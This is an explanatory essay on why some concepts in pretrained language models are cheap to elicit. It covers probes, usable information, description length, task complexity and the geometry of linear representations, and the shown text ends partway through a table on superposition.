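# What makes a concept in a pretrained model cheap to elicit

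## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Eliciting a concept means getting a trained AI model to use or report something it already represents. Some concepts can be elicited with almost no data, while others need a great deal. How much data a concept needs has surprisingly little to do with how hard the concept is for a person.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks given to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, before any training to follow instructions. One task was to judge whether a claim is true. The other was to pick the better of two poems, with the better poem defined as the one that mentions the sun. On the first task, searching for a set of verdicts that fitted together, without using any correct labels, was as accurate as training on them. The same search did no better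 than guessing on the poems.

This looks backwards, because any text editor can find the word "sun", but no simple program can check facts. So how hard a concept is to elicit is not the same as how hard the task is, and explaining what elicitation difficulty does mean requires some terms.

### Inside a pretrained model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights. Developers feed the network text from across the internet, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks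 or months. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

During pretraining, nobody tells the network what truth or politeness is. But a network that keeps track of them will predict text better, since people answer a rude letter differently from a polite one. Concepts arise as by-products of prediction, so it takes research to find out which ones a given model has and in what form.

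As the model processes an input, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token at every layer. In a mid-sized model, each vector has a few thousand entries. These vectors are the model's activations, or its representation of the input. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that each layer of a transformer reads the vector and adds something to it, so information builds up from layer to layer.

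A concept (many papers write "feature") is a property that an input can have to some degree or not at all, such as being true, polite or about France. Barez and colleagues warn that some concepts a network uses may have no human name. A concept has a linear representation when it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is that direction and h is the activation vector, the product φ·h roughly measures how strongly the input has the property, and adding φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards that property.

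Researchers have three main tools for getting a concept out. Prompting changes only the text that goes in. A prompt can put the question directly ("zero-shot") or show some worked examples first ("few-shot"), and researchers then look at which token the model makes most likely, or more finely at the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller body of examples or rewards chosen for the task, and so changes the weights. A linear probe leaves the model frozen. The researcher records the activations h for a set of labelled inputs and fits a vector w and a number b so that

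p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for inputs that have the concept and near 0 for the rest. A probe of this kind takes a weighted sum and does nothing else. If it works on fresh inputs, the model's own layers have probably done most of the work.

### Present, accessible, salient, acted upon

Papers in this area often say that a model "knows" something or "has" a concept. That can mean at least four things.

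- The information is present: some reader, however powerful, could recover the concept from the activations.
- The concept is accessible: a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can recover it from little data.
- The concept is salient: where several concepts fit the same prompt or labels, the model favours this one over its rivals.
- The model acts on the concept: its output depends on it.

Saying that a model contains information about a concept is a very weak claim. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. They hold plenty of information about the enemy's plans, which a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could extract, but they are noise to anyone else. The claim is close to trivial for language models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*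 (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) notes that a transformer's activations, treated as exact numbers, preserve everything in the input. A powerful enough program reading these activations could therefore reconstruct the input and use its own knowledge to judge it, so its success would not show what the model had worked out.

Computation can make information that is already present easier to access. In classical information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. But decrypting a message helps a reader with limited computing power, and Xu and colleagues build their theory around this fact. The layers of a network can also make information more accessible. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model (0.6 billion parameters) sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion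 that either followed from them or contained one edit that made it invalid. The text alone determines whether the conclusion follows, so the information is there from the start. Yet linear probes on the first four layers did little better than chance. By the sixteenth layer, a probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one about 95% of the time.

Even when a concept is accessible in a model, elicitation methods may find a different one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used public statements that had both a rating for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. They asked a model about correctness, but most of the elicitation methods they tried sorted the statements by politics. This result alone doesn't show whether correctness was readable from the model in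 the first place. Their test with school mathematics gives clearer evidence. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions, and they did markedly worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The mathematics was the same, but the methods picked up on the character's agreement instead.

The sun poems are another example. Whether a poem contains the word "sun" must be among the easiest things to read off a model's activations. But a request for the better poem could refer to many concepts, such as rhythm, imagery and originality, and nothing in the request or the model's training indicates that "better" means mentioning the sun. Wen and colleagues designed the task this way so that it would be impossible without labels.

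The remaining step is from salience to action, and the small model in the logic test failed at it completely. Villuri and colleagues gave it 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered YES every time. Yet its YES score exceeded its NO score by more for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in about 89% of comparisons. The question had made the right concept salient, but the model's bias toward YES was too strong for even an invalid conclusion to produce a NO. Subtracting one fixed number from the difference between the scores raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

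Sometimes a model seems to encode the correct answer but fails to produce it even after many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. On 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge already shows in the output scores. Gekhman and colleagues, however, found that their probes outperformed several kinds of output score, by 40% on average. Part of the disagreement may arise because Villuri and colleagues studied the checking of inferences, while Gekhman and colleagues studied the recall of facts.

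The opposite mistake is to take a good probe result as proof that the model uses the concept. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the standard caution that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has any causal role. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists different interpretations that researchers have given a good score, including the quality of the representation, the readability of the information and its extractability. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention, in which one changes the activations along the supposed direction and checks whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues include this causal test in their definition of a feature.

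The four claims also don't form a strict hierarchy. Barez and colleagues collect cases in which networks compute with nonlinear structures that no single direction captures. A linear probe could miss a concept represented this way even though the model relies on it constantly.

### Where the question comes from

The question in its present form comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels tend to outperform the weaker model. They explained that the labels had mostly elicited what the strong model could already do, rather than teaching it much. Their list of open problems near the end of the paper includes "What makes a concept easy or hard to elicit?", immediately followed by a request for a good definition of salience. It also includes the question of why results were so much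 better on ordinary language tasks than on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the idea had precursors. In 2022, Paul Christiano and others posed the theoretical problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model more capable than its overseers to report what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. In 2020, John Wentworth conjectured that neural networks tend towards "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit.

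Burns and colleagues also suggested that salience might be measured by how well a linear probe recovers the concept. This is useful to know, but it measures accessibility. By that standard, the word "sun" would be highly salient in a poem, and the label-free search should have found it. Measuring salience requires comparing a concept with its rivals under a particular prompt or set of labels, which can't be done by training a probe for one concept at a time.

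### Pointing and building

If a model already represents the concept its developers want, training only has to select it from the concepts the model has. A few examples may be enough, even if some are wrong. If the model lacks the concept, training has to build it entirely from the training data, errors included. This difference matters most where people cannot reliably check the answers, because their labels might be good enough to select an existing concept but too unreliable to teach a new one well.

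There is decent evidence that much of today's training after pretraining points the model to things it has already learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to mathematics, translation and instruction-following, and for some of these tasks a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes a similar view of character. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant.

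However, a capability can be present in a pretrained model and still be hard to elicit. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues worked with models fresh out of pretraining, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Further training by the developers cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a round of training has taught a model new behaviour or strengthened behaviour it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this can't be inferred from whether the training used demonstrations or rewards. Good enough demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would never have produced, and reward training that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it did before. The distinction also matters for safety testing, as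 *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) stresses. If a short round of fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the skill was probably already in the model, and a test that only prompted the model would have missed it.

### Three candidate causes

Some concepts are easier to elicit than others partly because of the geometry of a model's activations. A probe can easily find a concept that has a clear direction of its own. But models may well represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a probe for one concept also picks up traces of others. Barez and colleagues consider this hypothesis plausible but unproven.

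Frequency in the training data is another factor. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurred in pretraining. Burns and colleagues worried that people had discussed many of their test tasks online in some form, which may have made the relevant abilities artificially easy to elicit. Knowledge that no one has written down might be much harder to elicit.

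The intended concept may also compete with a rival, a concept that agrees with it on most of the available examples, so that the examples do little to tell the two apart. For a model more capable than its supervisors, the rival that most concerned Burns and colleagues is "what a human would say". A model trained on human text will represent this concept very well. It also fits human labels perfectly, including the mistaken ones, which the truth does not fit.

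## Measuring how easily a concept can be read out or brought into use

Testing any of these explanations requires a numerical measure of how easily a concept can be elicited. Probe accuracy is the obvious candidate, but if a probe detects sarcasm from a model's activations 95% of the time, it doesn't follow that the model represents sarcasm, or that it represents sarcasm better than a concept on which a probe reaches only 80%.

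### What probe accuracy hides

A probe is trained, so it may learn the task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Transformers lose almost no information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts practically never produce the same final activation vector. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. The first case is impossible because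 some setting of the weights always separates the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore avoid that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions. Rounding the numbers coarsely, as developers do to save memory, can break the guarantee.

The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, so the mere presence of information says nothing about what pretraining achieved.

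To check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it kept in all contexts. Pretraining cannot have organised the activations around random tags, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised them. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 widened the gap to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy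 on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

Random tags are an imperfect control, though. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best model for predicting them is a pure memoriser, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that would be the least selective of those compared if judged by control tasks, but was the most selective on a different test.

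A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

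### How much a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues deal with the problem by making the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. A predictor that gives the correct label a probability p incurs −log₂ p bits of surprise: none if p is 1, one bit if p is 1/2, and more than three if p is 1/10. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the activations X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing the activations. The usable information is the difference:

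I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

For a concept that half the inputs have, guessing leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per label. If the best linear probe reduces that to 0.3 bits, then linear probes can use 0.7 bits of information about the concept. If V contains every possible function, the formula becomes Shannon's mutual information, and the problem with lossless activations returns. With a smaller V, the activations can contain all the information about a concept even though the functions in V can barely use it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can happen when the activations encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

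Most researchers use linear probes as V, the family of allowed probes. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, call the link between linear probes and ease of extraction spurious. A small neural network sometimes explains the labels better than a linear probe, even after a penalty for its flexibility, and a linear probe with thousands of weights can overfit. They choose the probe separately for each task and representation, using a Bayesian score that trades fit against flexibility. With this method, random representations did not beat pretrained ones on any of 28 tasks, although they sometimes had when compared by accuracy.

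But usable information depends on the best predictor in V, regardless of how many labels are needed to find it. Someone who wants to elicit a concept from a few examples also needs to know how many labels that takes.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the cost of finding the probe along with the quality of its predictions. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's activations for a set of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives a label the probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. Bob has no trained probe at the start, however, so the message must also give him the means to build one. The simpler of Voita and Titov's two methods works like this:

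1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting point and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. With K possible labels, each one takes log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, which is larger.
5. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until no labels remain. The total number of bits is the description length.

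An invented example shows what this measure adds to accuracy. Suppose 160 sentences are labelled for two yes/no concepts, A and B. For either concept, a probe trained on all 160 labels is right about 95% of the time on new sentences. If it also assigns each of its answers a probability of 95%, encoding a label takes about 0.3 bits on average (0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32). The concepts differ only in how many labels the probe needs to reach that accuracy.

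| Labels | A: bits per label | A: bits for the block | B: bits per label | B: bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 41–80 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.7 | 28 |
| 81–160 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | | 57 | | 98 |

Probes for the two concepts are equally accurate, but sending the labels takes 57 bits for A and 98 for B. If Alice had the finished probe from the start, she would need 48 bits for either concept (160 labels at 0.3 bits each). The extra bits, 9 for A and 50 for B, are needed to find the concept. For A, all 9 come from the first 20 labels.

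Ranking tasks by probe accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. When Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. One layer up, where the vectors reflect context, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. For the lowest layer, the ranking by accuracy was wrong under eight of ten probe designs, while the ranking by description length was right under all ten.

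Their second method sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights whose exact values matter less. It gave similar results. This suggests that needing few examples and needing only a small probe are both signs of the same strong regularity in the activations.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* extends the idea from probes to fine-tuning. It adds up the bits needed to send the training labels while the model learns from them, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need to send labels for the same number of fresh examples. As in the table, the difference measures what training had to supply. If the labels are random, it is zero on average, however much the model trains. The paper also explains why one example is sometimes enough. A single yes/no label can rule out many candidate rules at once, so if a pretrained model already has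 the right rule among a few candidates, one example may identify it. *Bits That Count* applied the measure empirically and found that a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance, if the model already had the capability.

The measure has to exclude formatting. A model's score will jump when it learns to begin with "The answer is", even if its answers are no more accurate, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself.

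### Task complexity

Besides using labels, a developer can bring out what a model can do by writing a prompt or training a small set of extra weights. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. As evidence, some supporters pointed to how few examples adaptation needs, others to how few weights it changes, and others to how much a good prompt can achieve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared all three methods on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

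A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each output. The score of a program P is its average score over that distribution. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version allows the program to use a model's weights θ without paying for them:

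C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English. If the program can call a language model, a few lines may be enough. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program can reach a high score once it has access to the pretrained weights.

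No algorithm can compute these quantities in general. Even when the task is to output one particular string, its complexity is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell which. Researchers can still find a program that works and use its length as an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can do this only for the conditional complexity, because nobody has a good short program for these tasks that works without a model. They therefore cannot measure the difference between the conditional and unconditional complexity.

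They measure a program's length as the size of a Python script plus any data it needs, excluding standard software libraries. They turn the three kinds of adaptation into programs as follows.

- For a prompt, the program stores the text in compressed form, using the model's own predictions to compress it. Text that the model finds likely costs little.
- For training examples, the program stores the examples, decompresses a batch with the model, trains on it and moves on. This closely resembles Alice and Bob's procedure.
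- For an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, the program stores those weights. A standard adapter costs 16 bits per weight.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the unadapted models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and the script that runs a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself, so the prompt text probably took a few hundred bits. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

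The last few points of accuracy can require a much longer program. The 151-kilobyte program mentioned earlier raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. But SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, levelled off only near 5×10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so the program seems to have contained a full replacement set of weights.

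Post-training, the further training done by a model's developers, makes these programs much shorter. Extra length beyond about 10⁴ bits made almost no difference to a post-trained model's score. Post-training also raised the highest score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Part of the reason may be that post-training included the training data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test.

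Since these are upper bounds, they can show that a task needs few bits but not that it needs many. For example, the bound for SmolLM3 is 6.2 gigabytes, but the GSM8K training data compress to about 3×10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle arrive at the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter. Sixteen bits per adapter weight is probably an overestimate too. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that standard adapters for one model could store about 2 bits of random text per weight, though the true capacity may be higher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compressed one adapter for mathematics to about 7,700 bits and one for code to about 3,400. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to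 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

### Does cheap adaptation mean that nothing was learned?

The superficial alignment hypothesis had critics before anyone measured program lengths. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy kept growing as a power of the number of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and multi-step questions, whereas it should have levelled off early if fine-tuning taught only format. Their error analysis suggested that the later gains came from better reasoning, since formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples while reasoning errors continued to fall.

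They also showed how easily an evaluation can confuse the two. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 general examples of good chatbot answers and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. A researcher who relied on these preferences would have concluded that 1,000 general examples were enough.

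Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly. They took pretrained Llama 2 models and retrained only the final layer, which turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token, to imitate the chat versions of the same models. This recovered all of the chat models' improvement in avoiding harmful and toxic answers, and on average 78% of their improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one example, the partly adapted model set out a bakery bill in neat steps, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues concluded that alignment is largely but not wholly superficial.

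Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that a task may need any amount of information to reach the very highest scores. Their definition therefore includes the score δ, and the hypothesis no longer implies that performance levels off after a few examples. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that superficial knowledge need not be linearly readable. When they tested the final-layer method on Olmo3-7B, the programs it produced for GSM8K were longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found.

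The second reply is convincing. Retraining the final layer is just one way to adapt a model, and where it fails, a short prompt may succeed. The first reply resolves less of the dispute, because it responds to Raghavendra and colleagues by changing the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say what length counts as short or what score counts as high, so it is hard to say what result would refute their version. The two sides largely agree on the facts. On many tasks, a little information produces most of the improvement, and the rest takes much more data.

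It is still unclear whether that remaining improvement is new learning. A few hundred bits of prompt are too few to teach arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have had most of the ability behind its 72.2%. Slow improvement over thousands of examples would be expected if training were building a skill, but it could also mean that the examples are an inefficient way to elicit a skill the model already has.

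### What the measures leave out

All these measures start from a fixed set of labels or a fixed scoring rule, so, like probe accuracy, they do not show which of several rival concepts the labels have picked out, or whether the model acts on that concept. A good probe score for fairness or harm is therefore limited evidence about a model's values. Measuring two rival concepts separately, on examples where they call for different labels, shows how easily each can be elicited. A later section discusses whether the model adopts the more easily elicited one during fine-tuning.

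How hard a concept is to elicit also depends on the learner. A concept's description length depends on the type of probe, and the excess description length of fine-tuning changes with the learning rate. Comparisons between concepts are meaningful only if the researcher holds these choices fixed.

Task complexity doesn't require choosing a probe, but it measures program length and doesn't count running time. A short script can generate a million arithmetic problems with their answers and train a model on all of them. Because the script is short, this counts as easy elicitation, even though the model may have learned a great deal from the training. The measure also needs a scoring function, which is easy to write for school mathematics but hard for good judgement.

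All the scores so far apply to the kind of inputs the researcher sampled, and performance may differ on other kinds. A broader family of scores is meant to predict performance on those other inputs from how much structure a model has learned overall, before anyone chooses a task. In May 2026, Li's *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* showed that such a prediction can be the opposite of the actual result. ("OOD", out of distribution, refers to inputs unlike those in training.) Li trained small transformers on two artificial datasets. Dataset A had a rich, repetitive background, and the pattern that determined the label appeared in only 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had a plainer background, and the pattern appeared in 95% of its sequences.

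The score for overall structure, which was based on how well each model predicted its own kind of data, favoured A in all three runs. Li then changed the background and tested probes on the frozen models. The model trained on B did better in two of the three runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and worse in the third by less than one. When Li made the label pattern equally common in both datasets, the score still favoured A, but B's average advantage on the probe test shrank to about half a percentage point.

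The experiment is small and synthetic, and it does not test description length for a particular concept, which is computed from labels for that concept. But it is evidence against assuming that a concept is accessible because the model is good at prediction in general. A model can learn a lot from its data but little about the property a researcher wants to read out.

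## How a concept comes to have its own direction, and why some do not

Linear probes can recover many concepts from language models, including sentiment, gender and truthfulness. This is odd because training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, not directly for storing concepts as directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store them that way anyway. Where the hypothesis is right, a simple probe should be able to find the concept, though the number of labels it needs also depends on how strong the direction is and what overlaps with it.

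### What it means to have a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h and has a vector u(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h·u(y)). They define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, so pairs of words can demonstrate it. "King" and "queen", like "man" and "woman", ideally differ only in gender. Gender has a linear representation if u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of a single vector v.

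A linear readout then follows in one line. Dividing the probabilities of the two words gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = α h·v

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So if the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations, exactly as in a linear probe. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for steering. Where the concept also has a direction among the text vectors, adding that direction to h raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves unrelated odds, such as those of "King" over "king", unchanged.

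"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts, mostly grammatical forms, relations between words and translations, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, all but the relation between a thing and one of its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than the differences between random words did. The vectors could also steer the model's predictions. After "Long live the", adding more of the gender vector moved "queen" to the top of the list of likely next words and "king" out of the top five.

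A direction defined by word pairs is less mixed with other concepts than one that a probe learns. If the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect whether a text is about men. Word pairs avoid this by holding gender fixed. But the definition applies only to a model's final vectors, and researchers usually probe intermediate layers.

It also does not determine angles. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every text vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, changes no probabilities. Parallel vectors stay parallel, but lengths and angles can change, so whether two concepts are at right angles depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues choose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis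 is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Why predicting the next word produces directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model of language, in which a list of yes/no concepts determines the next word. The text so far settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it refers to a man or a woman.

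Take gender, and start with the texts that leave it open. Suppose that after every such text the model gives odds of 3 to 2 for male over female, whichever pair of words expresses the difference. Then

h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = log(2/3) and h·(u(woman) − u(man)) = log(2/3)

for every such h. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that h is at right angles to the gap between the two differences. Within the space that these text vectors span, there can therefore be no gap, and the two differences are the same vector. This is the condition of matched log-odds. It holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real language often breaks it. "The blacksmith was a" and "The midwife was a" both leave gender open, with very different odds.

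The other half of the explanation concerns texts that do settle gender. After one that settles it as female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the vectors for "king" and "queen" further apart. Let w be the vector of a text that settles gender as female and, to keep things simple, let −w be the vector of one that settles it as male. If v is the difference u(queen) − u(king), the loss on these two texts is proportional to exp(−w·v). Each step of gradient descent then adds a positive multiple of w to v, so that after many steps

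v = v₀ + a·w

where v₀ is the random starting point and a grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The difference between "woman" and "man" starts from another random point, but it receives pushes in the same direction. In the end a·w swamps both starting points, and the two differences become parallel.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for any two distinct text vectors that stay fixed during training. If the text vectors are also trained, from a suitable starting point, they line up with the same direction. The proof isolates one part of the training problem, so it shows a tendency, not a guaranteed outcome in a real model. In simulations of three to seven concepts with random dependencies, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, the differences were only partly aligned.

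The explanation works best for concepts that determine which of two words comes next. Jiang and colleagues assume that every concept can be identified from the next word, which is roughly true of gender or language. But whether an argument is fair may become apparent only over several sentences. Their theory allows for a fairness direction but gives no particular reason to expect one.

More recent work asks why alignment is so often incomplete. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The vector from circle to square may differ between red and blue objects, and the cosine α between the two versions measures how consistent the shape direction is. For a simple network without nonlinear functions, they work out where α ends up after training:

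α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν_x is the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. Alignment is perfect if either ratio is zero, but α is only 0.6 if both are 0.25. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may well matter in next-token prediction, because the next token is partly random.

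Imperfect alignment makes labels from one context less useful in another. Suppose a shape probe trained on red objects would misclassify about 2% of blue ones if the shape direction were identical for both colors. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, it would misclassify about 11% when α is 0.6 and do no better than guessing when α is zero. They also prove that common nonlinear functions weaken alignment in very wide networks with one hidden layer. In Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google, they switched off the nonlinear function just before the activations they read. This improved alignment for all 18 translation concepts they tested, and improved or preserved the probe's transfer to new cases for 17 of them, though the average gain in transfer was only about one percentage point. A direction may also change while the model is in use, as *Linear representations in language models can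 change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports.

### More concepts than dimensions

In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions and accepts some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this under the right conditions, but it remains an unproven hypothesis about language models.

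Toy Models of Superposition trained a small network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weighted errors on more important features more heavily. To reconstruct each feature, the network took the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction, added a constant and set negative results to zero. With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on how often they were absent. When features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

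The pentagon shows how much concepts interfere when they share dimensions. Suppose each concept has a direction of length 1, at 72 degrees to its neighbours. The dot products are as follows.

| Readout for concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only concept 1 present | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
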